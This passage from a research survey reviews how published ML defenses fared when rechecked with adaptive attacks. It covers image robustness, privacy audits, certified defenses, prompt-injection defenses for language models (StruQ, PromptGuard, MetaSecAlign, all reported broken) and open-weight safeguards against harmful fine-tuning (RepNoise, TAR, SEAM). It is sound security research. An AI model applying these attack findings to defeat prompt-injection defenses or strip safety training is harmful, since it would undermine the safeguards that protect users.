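SELENA's designers had proved that their group of models reveals nothing about a record to someone who queries only that record, but the proof does not cover similar records. Suppose the training data contains two nearly identical photos of a bird, one of them mislabeled "airplane". When the final model trains on the correctly labeled photo, the label it learns may come from models trained on the mislabeled one, and so may be "airplane". Aerni and colleagues found such pairs in CIFAR-10, though the designers had thought them unlikely in practice. When a copy of each mislabeled canary was always in the training data, the attack identified 99.7% of members, though such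 copies resemble deliberate tampering with the data.

### Rechecks and a dissent from 2026

*Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) covers defenses against model inversion, an attack that reconstructs features of the training data, such as faces. Designers often test these defenses with one fixed attack, even when the defense alters the gradients that the attack follows. Simple changes to the attack's optimization raised measured leakage by a factor of 1.16 to 6.59, and several of the defenses with the best published results had some of the larger increases.

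*Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) tests defenses for tokenizers, which split text into pieces for a language model and can reveal what text they were built from. An attack's score is the chance that it ranks a random member of the training data above a random nonmember, so random guessing scores 0.5. Removing revealing tokens cut a naive attack's score to 0.548, but an adaptive attack scored 0.694. No defense tested reduced the adaptive attacks to chance at full scale.

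Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*, argue that membership inference is a weak threat under realistic conditions, and that relying on it leads developers to adopt defenses that reduce accuracy too much. If they are right, a defense that fails these rechecks might still be adequate in practice, even though its published protection figures would be wrong.

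### How these failures compare with the image cases

| Defense | Published | Rechecked | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial regularization | July 2018 | March 2020 | Weakened, and no better than stopping training early |
| MemGuard | September 2019 | March and July 2020 | Broken |
| InstaHide | 2020 | November 2020 | Broken |
| Gradient compression | By 2021 | October 2022 | Broken, according to Wu and colleagues |
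| RelaxLoss | 2022 | April 2024 | Weakened |
| SELENA | 2022 | April 2024 | Weakened |
| Data-free distillation | 2022 | April 2024 | Weakened, though its designers had not measured membership inference |
| HAMP | 2024 | April 2024 | Weakened |
| DP-SGD | 2016 | April 2024 | Held at 88% to 91% accuracy |

The 2024 verdicts are "weakened" because every defense still leaked less than the undefended model. Designers who meant to claim only that their defenses protect privacy on average could object that the canaries test a stronger claim.

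Several of these defenses failed because they hid a signal from the usual attack without removing it, which is also why most of the image defenses from 2018 failed. MemGuard and HAMP scrambled the confidence scores but left the labels informative, and InstaHide's sign flips disappeared when the attackers took absolute values.

The standard attack succeeded against both RelaxLoss and data-free distillation once Aerni and colleagues tested it on vulnerable records. A stronger attack alone would not have corrected the original results, because averaging across all records would still have hidden the people at risk.

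The signal may also be harder to remove. Aerni and colleagues cite Vitaly Feldman's proof that a classifier must memorize some training labels to reach the best possible accuracy when the data contains many rare cases. A defense that prevents all memorization would then reduce accuracy.

InstaHide's users cannot take back the encoded pictures they publish, just as developers cannot take back open model weights. A better encoding therefore protects only pictures that users have not yet released.

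## How often and how fast defenses fell

In four studies, researchers tailored attacks to each defense they tested. According to the headline results, they broke 10 of 10 detectors, 6 of 9 conference defenses, 13 of 13 peer-reviewed defenses and 12 of 12 language-model defenses, or 41 of 44 in total (93%). The rate was only 67% in the 2018 study, which covered every eligible paper at one conference. The rates differ partly because researchers counted results inconsistently and partly because of how they chose their targets.

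### The pooled count

| Recheck | How the defenses were chosen | Tested | Broken | Weakened | Held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, 2017 | First seven papers on detection | 10 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Athalye and colleagues, 2018 | Every eligible paper at one conference | 9 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Tramèr and colleagues, 2020 | Hand-picked, one per idea | 13 | 11 | 2 | 0 |
| Nasr and colleagues, 2025 | Hand-picked for variety | 12 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
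| Total for tailored attacks | | 44 | 37 | 5 | 2 |
| Croce and Hein, 2020 | Recent papers with usable models | 49 | 6 | 15 | 28 |
| Privacy rechecks, 2020–2022 | One or two defenses at a time | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Privacy recheck, 2024 | Defenses with no mathematical guarantee | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The 93% figure mixes two definitions of "broken". For the 2018 study it includes only complete breaks, but for the other three it also includes defenses that the attackers weakened. The rate is 84% (37 of 44) if only complete breaks count in all four studies, and 95% (42 of 44) if weakened defenses count too.

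Even the count of 37 depends on judgment calls. Carlini and Wagner summarized their results as five detectors that added no robustness, three that added a little and two that helped only on simple datasets. A strict reader could count the last two as weakened, which leaves eight broken. In the 2025 study, Spotlighting and Model Armor gave no useful protection on Gemini but kept attack success on GPT-5 Mini well below the undefended level. Counting both as weakened too lowers the broken total to 34 of 44, or 77%.

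The standard-suite row uses a cutoff because almost every model scored slightly below its published figure. The table counts a model as broken if its accuracy fell to about 1% or less, and as weakened if it stayed above that but lost more than five percentage points. By that rule, 21 of the 49 models (43%) were broken or weakened. The 2024 privacy row leaves out self-supervised learning, which its inventors had not proposed as a privacy defense.

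### Confidence intervals

A perfect score on a small sample is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose each defense has the same chance *p* of being breakable, and the attackers draw 13 at random. The chance that all 13 break is *p*¹³. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives

$$p = 0.05^{1/13} \approx 0.79$$

If fewer than 79% of defenses were breakable, the chance that every defense in the sample would be broken is less than 1 in 20. That 79% is a one-sided bound. A two-sided 95% interval starts at 75% because it leaves only 2.5% in the lower tail.

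But only 11 of those 13 defenses broke completely. The same reasoning then has to add up the chances of 11, 12 and 13 breaks, and the one-sided bound drops to 59%. For the 2018 sample, the lower end of the two-sided interval is the value of *p* that solves

$$\sum_{k=6}^{9} \binom{9}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{9-k} = 0.025$$

The answer is about 0.30. The matching calculation for six or fewer breaks puts the upper end at 0.93.

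| Sample | Share | Two-sided 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2018, broken: 6 of 9 | 67% | 30% to 93% |
| 2018, broken or weakened: 7 of 9 | 78% | 40% to 97% |
| 2017 and 2018, broken: 15 of 19 | 79% | 54% to 94% |
| 2020, broken: 11 of 13 | 85% | 55% to 98% |
| 2020, broken or weakened: 13 of 13 | 100% | 75% to 100% |
| All four, broken: 37 of 44 | 84% | 70% to 93% |
| All four, headline count: 41 of 44 | 93% | 81% to 99% |

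The third row combines the two studies that gave the attackers the least choice. It is a reasonable alternative to the 2018 figure, although it relies heavily on early detectors.

Pooling narrows the intervals, but they account only for random sampling error, not for attackers choosing which defenses to attack. They also depend on each defense being an independent trial, and the defenses in the 2018 sample represent only two ideas: obfuscated gradients, which were broken, and adversarial training, which survived. Nicholas Carlini also took part in all four studies, so the 44 results do not come from independent teams of attackers.

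### Which way the samples lean

Only two of the 44 defenses held, and both were among the nine in the 2018 sample. If every pair of the 44 had been equally likely to hold, the chance that both would be in that sample is (9 × 8)/(44 × 43), or 3.8%. This is modest evidence that the 2018 sample differed from the hand-picked sets.

The most likely reason is that the other three sets contained hardly any plain adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues wanted each defense to illustrate a new idea, and by 2020 adversarial training was no longer new. A set chosen for novelty will therefore miss the method with the best record, even if the attackers aren't trying to pick weak targets.

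They report choosing some defenses that they expected to be weak and others that they expected to be strong. They suspected from the start that an adaptive attack would easily break the sparse Fourier defense. But they also broke all four defenses they had chosen for their apparent strength: three ensemble defenses that looked like the strongest of their kind, and a new training loss that improved on an earlier defense.

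Publication habits also bias the published failure rate upward. Carlini and colleagues, who built the AutoAdvExBench test for AI agents, write that researchers do not usually consider breaking a single defense worth publishing. Attack papers instead tend to present a failure that many defenses share. Suppose 20 people each attack a different defense and 10 succeed. If none of them publishes their result individually, and someone later collects the 10 successes into one paper, readers will see 10 out of 10 when the true rate was 50%.

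Successful attacks can also go unreported. Someone who breaks a defense in an afternoon may never write it up, so that defense is still listed as having no known break. Within a study, the best protection against selective reporting is to choose all the defenses before attacking any of them and report every result, as Tramèr and colleagues did.

#### Whether designers learned from earlier failures

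If designers learn from earlier breaks, old failure rates should overstate the risk to new defenses. The share of defenses completely broken was 67% in 2018, 85% in 2020 and 92% in 2025, but the samples differ too much to show a trend. They do show that the spread of adaptive testing between 2017 and 2020 was not enough to make new defenses withstand attack.

One line of defenses shows how learning can fall short. In 2017, Cao and Gong proposed classifying a picture by looking at the region around it, on the theory that an adversarial example would not survive small random changes. He and colleagues broke this in 2018 with high-confidence examples. Hu and colleagues then added a second check in 2019, which rejected pictures that were too hard to push over to another label. That check would have stopped the 2018 attack. Tramèr and colleagues looked for pictures that passed both checks at once,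 by starting from a high-confidence adversarial example and sliding it back toward the original photo:

$$x_\alpha = \alpha x' + (1-\alpha)x$$

The attackers blended the original image *x* with the adversarial example *x′*, using a weight α between 0 and 1. They searched for α by halving its range at each step, moving the blended image closer to the boundary between labels if it was too far away and farther from it if it was too sensitive to noise. They usually found a value that passed both checks, and otherwise started again from a new example. The detector caught none of the resulting images. Its designers had fixed the known weakness, but the new defense had a different one.

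ME-Net is a more encouraging case. It resembled earlier defenses that altered images at random and had fallen to adaptive attacks, but its designers tested it with the 2018 method for attacking defenses that lack a usable gradient. They did not average over the randomness properly, so they overestimated its robustness, but it still gave some protection when retested. If designers learned from earlier attacks in this way, defenses would be weakened rather than broken, and a count of complete successes would not show that improvement.

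Attackers learn too, and they can reuse a method against many defenses. Techniques that were new in 2018 were standard by 2020. A new defense has to withstand all of them, plus any invented after it is published.

### How few defenses anyone rechecks

To build AutoAdvExBench, Carlini and colleagues searched ten years of papers on arXiv, the main public archive for machine-learning research, and found 1,652 that appeared to propose defenses against adversarial examples, or about 165 a year. They reported that later work had shown "over thirty" peer-reviewed defenses to be ineffective, or roughly three a year.

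Known breaks therefore cover about 2% of the papers. The three tailored studies of image defenses drew on a similar number, 29 papers (seven in 2017, nine in 2018 and 13 in 2020, including one on speech). If we add all 35 papers from the AutoAttack tests and assume no overlap, the share rechecked is still below 4%.

These are rough estimates. A language model did part of the sorting, with instructions to keep doubtful cases, so some of the 1,652 papers are probably not defenses. Many others are small variations on adversarial training that a single attack would test equally well. A narrower denominator is the 211 papers that supplied the benchmark's defenses. If all thirty or so broken defenses came from that group, they would make up about 14% of it. The yearly average also hides changes in the size of the field, so it is a poor guide to any particular year.

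Without further assumptions, the record is consistent with anywhere from 2% to nearly 100% of defenses being breakable. Narrowing this range requires assuming that the rechecked defenses resemble the rest, and they may not. Attackers prefer prominent papers from leading conferences, which reviewers have already filtered, so the neglected defenses may well be worse. But attackers also prefer defenses that make bold claims, which are easier to refute than modest ones, so the claims of the neglected defenses may be more likely to survive.

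Practical obstacles also affect what gets tested. Carlini and colleagues could not get the code running for about 78% of the 211 papers after a few hours' work on each. They stress that this doesn't make the papers wrong, but an attacker would have to do substantial work before starting the attack.

### Time from publication to break

The table below covers the 19 defense papers for which both dates are known at least to the month. The start date is that of the first public version where possible. For InstaHide it is the conference date, and for the 2018 conference papers it is the submission deadline, since submissions normally became public at once.

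| Defense | Public | Attack public | Months | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second network (Gong) | Apr 2017 | May 2017 | 1 | Broken |
| Reduced input (Bhagoji) | Apr 2017 | May 2017 | 1 | Broken |
| Density and dropout (Feinman) | Mar 2017 | May 2017 | 2 | One broken, one weakened |
| Extra class and batch comparison (Grosse) | Feb 2017 | May 2017 | 3 | Both broken |
| Inner-layer network (Metzen) | Feb 2017 | May 2017 | 3 | Broken |
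| Inner-layer components and blur (Li) | Dec 2016 | May 2017 | 5 | Both broken |
| Five ICLR 2018 defenses (Buckman, Ma, Guo, Xie, Song) | Oct 2017 | Feb 2018 | 3 | All broken |
| Defense-GAN | Oct 2017 | Feb 2018 | 3 | Weakened |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Oct 2017 | Oct 2020 | 36 | Broken |
| Adversarial regularization | Jul 2018 | Mar 2020 | 20 | Weakened |
| MemGuard | Sep 2019 | Jul 2020 | 10 | Broken |
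| InstaHide | Jul 2020 | Nov 2020 | 4 | Broken |
| StruQ | Feb 2024 | Oct 2025 | 20 | Broken |
| PromptGuard | May 2025 | Oct 2025 | 5 | Broken |
| MetaSecAlign | Jul 2025 | Oct 2025 | 3 | Broken |

The median time to a break is 3 months, and the range is 1 to 36 months. Stochastic activation pruning took the longest to break, because the attack from early 2018 worked only on a faulty copy of the defense. Counting that attack would reduce the longest time to 20 months and leave the median unchanged.

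The median depends heavily on two attack papers, which together account for 12 of the 19 entries. Taking one typical figure from each of the seven attack papers used for the table gives a median of 5 months instead, which is still short compared with how long a defense might be in use.

Most of the thirteen defenses from the 2020 study are missing because their papers give only a conference year, which can be many months after the first public version. A defense may also have been broken before a large recheck broke it. For example, Tramèr and colleagues note that Hosseini and colleagues had independently published a very similar attack on The Odds are Odd in July 2019. Likewise, the times for the language-model defenses are too long if someone else broke those defenses earlier.

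These intervals mostly reflect when a capable attacker tried to break each defense. StruQ lasted 20 months and MetaSecAlign lasted three, but the same paper broke both, so StruQ's longer survival doesn't show that it was harder to break.

### Defenses that have not fallen yet

A median time to break that is calculated only from broken defenses leaves out every defense that remains unbroken. Statisticians call the unbroken ones censored observations, because their full survival time is unknown. If a defense was published 18 months ago and nobody has broken it, its time to break is more than 18 months and might be infinite.

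Suppose ten defenses are published on the same day. Researchers break three of them in month 3 and stop testing five of the others after month 6. They keep testing the last two and break one in month 12. Counting the six unbroken defenses as secure gives a break rate of 40%. Excluding the five that researchers stopped testing gives four out of five, or 80%.

The usual remedy, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, counts each defense only for as long as someone was watching it:

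$$S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t} \left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

*S(t)* is the estimated share of defenses still unbroken at time *t*, *dᵢ* is the number that broke at time *tᵢ*, and *nᵢ* is the number still under observation just before *tᵢ*. Three of ten defenses broke in month 3, which leaves 70% unbroken. One of the two still under observation broke in month 12, which halves the unbroken share to 35%. The estimated share broken after a year is therefore 65%.

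This estimate works only if the five neglected defenses were about as breakable as the ones people kept attacking. That is doubtful for machine-learning defenses. Attackers may abandon a defense because it resists them, which would make the estimate too high, or ignore one because it looks too weak to be interesting, which would make it too low.

The 2018 sample largely avoids this problem because the attackers examined all nine defenses at about the same time. About three months after submission, they had valid breaks for five of the nine. In 2020, a corrected attack broke a sixth, stochastic activation pruning. The share broken therefore rose from 56% in early 2018 to 67% by late 2020, so even a complete sample has to state its cutoff date.

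A defense's age is also a poor measure of how much testing it has survived. The network by Mądry and colleagues withstood the 2018 attacks and lost only about three points of accuracy to AutoAttack in 2020, so it has survived repeated attempts by strong attackers. The cascade variant by Na and colleagues passed the same 2018 recheck, which is good evidence that it withstood the attacks of that time but weaker evidence that it would withstand later ones. A 2018 defense that nobody has attacked has been public for just as long, but its survival is no evidence that it works.

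## Defenses that survived, and what they had in common

Besides the adversarial training used by Mądry and colleagues, two other kinds of defense have held up well. Randomized smoothing relies on a proof about changes to a picture, and differential privacy on one about training data. Researchers have found ways around both proofs and many mistakes in the code that implements the defenses, but none of the attacks described here disproves the theorems.

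### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as one problem with two nested parts:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{|\delta_i|\le\epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here θ is the network's weights and δ is the change to the picture, which can alter each value by at most ε. The inner part is the attacker's problem of finding the permitted change that raises the loss most. The outer part is the problem of finding weights that keep the average of those worst losses low. If training could bring that average close to zero, hardly any permitted change would fool the network, whatever method the attacker used.

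The inner part can be solved exactly for the toy cat classifier with 3,072 weights of 0.05, and the worst change lowers the score by 4.8. If a retrained version uses only 300 of the numbers, with weights of 0.1, the worst change lowers the score by 0.031 × 0.1 × 300, or 0.93. Any cat photo that scores above 0.93 is then safe. But this version ignores nine tenths of the picture, so it will probably make more mistakes on ordinary photos.

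Nobody can solve the inner problem, finding the worst change to each picture, exactly for a network of useful size. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with seven steps of projected gradient descent on each picture, then updated the weights on the altered picture. The update treats the altered picture as fixed, even though the worst change depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimization, justifies this for smooth functions when the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly here, but the loss on attacked pictures still fell steadily during training.

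Robustness depends heavily on the strength of the attack used in training. When Mądry and colleagues trained a network against an attack that took a single large step, it learned to recognize the narrow set of altered pictures that attack produced and had no robustness against the multi-step attack. Robustness also depends on network size. Small networks trained against the multi-step attack gave every picture the same label, so the team made theirs ten times wider.

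The method takes about eight gradient computations per weight update, seven for the attack steps and one for the update itself, compared with one in ordinary training. It also lowered accuracy on unmodified CIFAR-10 images from 95.2% to 87.3%.

### Three points in over two years

In July 2017 the same team started a public contest, *cifar10 challenge* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). They released their training code, kept the weights of one network secret and invited anyone to attack the network. That December they released the weights and opened a leaderboard for white-box attacks. The same network scored 47% in the 2018 recheck.

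| Date | Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | 20-step gradient attack | 47.04% |
| August 2018 | The same attack from ten random starts | 45.21% |
| August 2018 | Distributionally Adversarial Attack | 44.71% |
| October 2019 | MultiTargeted | 44.03% |
| March 2020 | AutoAttack | 44.04% |

CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, and 22 months of better attacks fooled the network on about 300 more of them. Running the original attack ten times accounted for more than half of that increase.

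Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) introduced MultiTargeted in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*. The ordinary attack pushes toward whichever wrong label currently scores highest. Suppose brightening a cat photo raises the score for "dog" but never above "cat", while darkening it raises "frog" above "cat". An attack from a random start goes the wrong way half the time, so two tries succeed 75% of the time. MultiTargeted pushes toward each wrong label separately and always finds "frog". In their experiments with linear classifiers, the ordinary attack did worse when fewer wrong labels were within reach, and they describe having fewer within reach as a mark of a good classifier. The usual test therefore slightly overstated the accuracy of robust networks in particular.

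Later attacks have reduced the accuracy of networks of this kind only slightly further. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) introduced an attack that beat AutoAttack on all 47 models tested, but by only 0.1 points on average. The network by Mądry and colleagues was not one of the 47. No one has proved that its accuracy under attack can't fall below 44%, so a new kind of attack could still lower it.

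The figure also covers only one kind of change. Athalye and colleagues note that training against small changes to every brightness value gives limited robustness when the attacker's changes are bounded by a different measure of distance.

### Randomized smoothing

A certified defense proves, for each image, that no change below a stated size can alter the classifier's label. In 2019 most methods for proving this worked only on small networks. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) analyzed a method that works with a classifier of any size. The method adds random noise to an image many times, runs the classifier on each noisy copy, and returns the most common label.

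The proof gives a radius within which the answer cannot change:

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, *p_A* is a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets the top label, and *p_B* is an upper bound on the probability that it gets the runner-up label. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The radius limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

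Suppose σ is 0.5 and the classifier labels at least 95% of noisy copies "cat", which leaves at most 5% for "dog". Φ⁻¹(0.95) is 1.645 and Φ⁻¹(0.05) is −1.645, so R = 0.25 × 3.29, or about 0.82. The answer stays "cat" under any change shorter than 0.82, even if the attacker knows everything about the system.

The proof works by finding the worst classifier that still labels 95% of the noisy copies "cat". That classifier has a flat boundary between "cat" and "dog", 1.645 standard deviations from the photo. Moving the photo that distance, 0.82, puts it on the boundary, with half the noisy copies on each side. Cohen and colleagues showed that no other classifier with the same 95% does worse, and that the formula can't give a larger radius without more information about the classifier.

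Nobody can compute the 95% exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates it by sampling, and the certificate holds only with a chosen level of confidence. If the network classifies all of 1,000 noisy copies as "cat", the tester can be 99.9% confident that the true share is at least 99.3%. With σ at 0.5, that gives a radius of 1.23, but it requires running the network 1,000 times for one photo.

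On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues chose the best noise level for each radius:

| Radius | Correct and certified | Correct on ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

These radii are small. An attacker with a budget of 1.0 could change one value from black to white, or 1,000 values by 8 steps out of 255. A change of 4 steps, a common limit in ImageNet tests, to all 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 color picture has a length of about 6.1, more than twice the largest radius in the table.

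### Attacks on what a certificate leaves out

A certificate establishes that a classifier's answer is stable, not that it is correct. In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) exploited this with an attack that makes large changes to a picture that a person barely notices. The changes go well past the original picture's certified radius, to a new picture that the classifier mislabels along with its neighbors. The system then issues a strong certificate for the wrong answer. Ghiasi and colleagues state that this does not invalidate the certificates, but it can fool anyone who treats a large radius as a sign that the label is right.

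The other gap arises because proofs use exact numbers, while computers round them. Suppose the true distance from a picture to the boundary is 0.5 and the program computes 0.5000001. An attacker could then alter the answer with a change whose length is between those two values, which is inside the certified radius. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, built such attacks against several certified classifiers. Under the weaker of their threat models, the attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time on random linear classifiers and up to 15% of the time on a neural network. Their remedy is to compute with intervals guaranteed to contain the true value, so that rounding can only make the radius smaller.

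Rounding attacks do break the stated guarantee. They differ from the breaks of 2018 because the repair leaves the defense's central idea unchanged.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can affect what a training method produces. Let *M* be the method, *D* a dataset, and *D′* the same dataset with one record added or removed. The method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results,

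$$P[M(D)\in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\, P[M(D')\in S] + \delta$$

Membership inference relies on how much more likely a result is when a record is in the training data than when it isn't. This ε, which is unrelated to the limit on changes to a picture, caps that ratio, apart from a small allowance δ for rare failures. At ε = 1.27 the cap is about 3.6, so an attacker who wrongly flags 0.1% of nonmembers can identify at most about 0.36% of members. At ε = 8 the cap is nearly 3,000, so a valid proof would still permit an attack that identifies almost every member at that false-alarm rate.

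DP-SGD, the usual way to train a network privately, computes a gradient for each record, shortens any gradient longer than a set limit, averages them over the batch and adds noise. The order of these steps is easy to get wrong. Suppose a batch has 100 records, the limit is 1, and an unusual record produces a gradient of length 50. Correct code shortens it to 1 and then divides by 100, so the record moves the average by 0.01, which the noise is large enough to hide. Code that divides first gets 0.5, which is under the limit, so the record moves the average by 0.5, fifty times too much. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) describes a published refinement of DP-SGD that made this mistake.

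### What privacy audits have found

An auditor can test the guarantee with a membership attack. If ε is 1.27, an attack with a 1% false-alarm rate can identify at most about 3.6% of members. If the auditor identifies 20% at the same false-alarm rate, over enough trials to rule out luck, then ε is at least ln(20), or about 3.0. An audit can refute a claimed ε but can't confirm it, because a better attack might identify more members.

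*Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022) reported an audit of an open-source implementation of Backpropagation Clipping, a new private training method that had outperformed the state of the art by a factor of 30. The audit showed with 99.9999999% confidence that the implementation did not meet its claimed privacy guarantee. The cause was a type of bug that the auditors had already seen several times.

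The choice of audit method affects how serious a bug appears. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) tested code with a claimed ε of 1.27 that clipped gradients only after averaging them across the batch. Every method tried could detect the violation, but the older ones put ε no higher than 10, which might suggest that some privacy remained. A newer method, which uses the whole trade-off between the attacker's two kinds of error, showed that ε was above 35, too high for a meaningful privacy guarantee.

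Such mistakes are common. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025) cites seven works that found bugs in differentially private software, some of which removed the privacy guarantee completely. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) sorts most violations into four groups: private data leaking into code that should not depend on it, wrong estimates of how much one record can change a result, the wrong amount of noise, and faulty basic components. In all four, the code fails to do what the proof requires. The difference between a faulty proof and faulty code may matter little to users, since a library that adds the wrong amount of noise leaks data even if the theorem is correct.

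### How the survivors stand on current models

The long record of adversarial training comes mostly from small images with few possible labels. Commercial models that take both images and text are still easy to mislead. Zhang and colleagues fooled GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 with altered images. Across six such models, their attempts to make a model misidentify people or miss sexual content succeeded 22% to 100% of the time. Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not help, because the model misperceives the image and answers accordingly. Zhang and colleagues had no access to the models' weights or design. Their results show that these products lack adequate protection, but not whether adversarial training at that scale would provide it.

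Randomized smoothing has no built-in limit on model size, because its proof assumes nothing about the classifier. But it requires running the model many times for each answer, and the model has to label noisy images well. The theorem covers only numerical changes to an input, so it gives no bound on the effect of rewording a prompt or changing the model's weights.

One form of differential privacy for language models protects private examples that a developer places in a model's prompt. *SnapAudit* (2025) audited such systems and identified two flaws in existing designs, including a wrong assumption about how much a single record could matter in an extreme case. It also demonstrated a coding error that ordinary tests easily miss, in which a programmer supplies the noise's variance where the software expects its standard deviation. If the standard deviation should be 3, the code uses 9, which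 reduces accuracy but protects privacy. If it should be 0.5, the code uses 0.25 and adds only half the noise required. This shortfall occurs only at large values of ε, so a test at small values does not detect it.

### Five shared features, tested against the failures

The three surviving defenses are a small sample, and they aren't independent, because the first guarantee for randomized smoothing used inequalities from differential privacy. Shared features are easy to find after the fact, so it is more useful to check whether failed defenses had them too.

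| Feature | In the survivors | A failed defense that had it too |
|---|---|---|
| A guarantee, or training against the worst case | Proofs for two, an attack during training for the third | Thermometer encoding with adversarial training, 80% to 30% |
| A simple mechanism | Attack and retrain, or limit and add noise | Random resizing and padding, 33% to 0% |
| A narrow, stated threat model | A maximum change to a picture, or one record | PixelDefend, 46% to 9% |
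| Independent attack | Public contest, outside audits | InstaHide, with its own public challenge |
| A visible cost | Lower accuracy, more computation | Adversarial regularization, no better than stopping training early |

The first feature separates the two groups best, though a proof deserves more trust than worst-case training. A proof rules out every attack that fits its assumptions, including attacks nobody has invented yet. SELENA's proof did not help because the attack fell outside its assumptions. Training against the worst case is only as good as the attack used to find it, which is why thermometer encoding did so badly. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* tested three variants of adversarial training (Feature Scatter, Interpolation and Sensible), and their robust accuracy fell from a reported 57–69% to 34–36%.

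Cao and Gong's region-based defense from 2017 resembles randomized smoothing but came without a proof, and it was soon broken. Cohen and colleagues proved that randomized smoothing keeps a prediction unchanged within a certain radius of the input, and they claimed nothing about larger perturbations.

Simplicity doesn't distinguish survivors from failures, since rounding brightness values and resizing a picture both failed and are as simple as adding noise, which survived. But complicated additions to adversarial training have a poor record. Thermometer encoding, PixelDefend, Parametric Noise Injection and MeanSparse failed to improve on adversarial training alone. On another MeanSparse network, which RobustBench listed in April 2026, accuracy fell from 72.08% under AutoAttack to 68.94% under a tailored attack.

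A narrow threat model makes a defense's claim testable but doesn't make it true. PixelDefend and the network by Mądry and colleagues claimed almost the same accuracy under the same limit on changes to the input, but only the latter held up when attacked. Independent attacks don't explain survival well either, because a defense counts as a survivor only if it has been attacked and held. They are useful as evidence of whether a defense works. The contests to break InstaHide and adversarial training were equally good ideas, though InstaHide was broken and adversarial training held.

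High accuracy on ordinary pictures is a good warning sign that a defense's robustness is overstated. Croce and Hein tested 25 CIFAR-10 models with changes of up to 8/255. Six were more than 90% accurate on ordinary pictures, and all six lost at least 15 points of their claimed robust accuracy. Of the other 19, only three lost more than 10 points. Backpropagation Clipping fits the same pattern, since its 30-fold advantage came with a broken guarantee.

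However, a defense can make a model less useful without protecting it. PIGuard made Gemini much less useful and still let most attacks through. The warning sign has also become less reliable as training has improved. By April 2026, RobustBench listed a combination of networks with 95.23% accuracy on ordinary pictures and 68.06% under attack. Its robust component was trained on 50 million synthetic images, so the defense gave up less accuracy but needed more data and computation.

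## Rechecks of safeguards built into open-weight models

Neither randomized smoothing nor differential privacy stops someone from retraining a model, so developers of open-weight models need other defenses. Researchers have proposed dozens, and since December 2024 four teams have published rechecks that cover about a dozen of them. None of the rechecked defenses withstood the strongest attacks, but the evidence is much better for some failures than for others.

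### Anchoring and self-destruction

Zloczower and colleagues surveyed fifteen defenses against harmful fine-tuning and sorted them by their intended effect on the attacker. Twelve are anchoring defenses, which try to stop harmful training from making progress. The other three are self-destruction defenses, which let the training succeed but ruin the model's general abilities in the process.

Domenic Rosati and colleagues introduced RepNoise, an anchoring defense, in 2024. Each layer of a language model encodes the text as a long list of numbers, called a representation, and passes it to the next layer. RepNoise trains the model until its representations of harmful questions and answers look like random noise, so that they contain no information that fine-tuning could use.

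TAR (Tamper Attack Resistance), by Tamirisa and colleagues (2024), is also an anchoring defense. Its designers put simulated attacks inside the training loop, much as adversarial training does for images:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

Here attack(θ) is the model's weights after simulated harmful fine-tuning. The first loss is high if the attacked model has recovered what the defense suppressed, and the second is high if the released model has lost ordinary abilities. The average covers only the attacks the designers chose to simulate, so the protection depends on how closely real attacks resemble them.

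SEAM, by Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), is a self-destruction defense. It trains the model so that the gradients for harmful and ordinary text point in opposing directions. Suppose a model has only two weights, the gradient of the harmful loss is (2, 1), and the gradient of the ordinary loss is (−2, 1). An attacker who uses gradient descent to reduce the harmful loss might change the weights by (−0.2, −0.1). The harmful loss changes by about 2 × (−0.2) + 1 × (−0.1) = −0.5, as the attacker wants. But the ordinary loss changes by about (−2) × (−0.2) + 1 × (−0.1) = +0.3, so the model gets worse at ordinary text.

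SEAM measures how strongly the two gradients oppose each other by the cosine of the angle between them, which is −0.6 in this example. Its training pushes the cosine toward −1, where any small step that helps the attacker does the most damage.

### RepNoise and TAR, run again

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated the designers' tests of two safeguards, RepNoise and TAR. They chose these two because both design teams had stated clearly which attackers they meant to stop. They attacked the models the designers had released and checked their reconstructions of the tests with both teams.

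The RepNoise paper reported that its model still refused more than 90% of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful questions and answers. The paper's code presented the training examples in the same order every time, so the attack always gave the same result. Qi and colleagues kept the code, data and settings but shuffled the examples and ran the attack five times with different random seeds.

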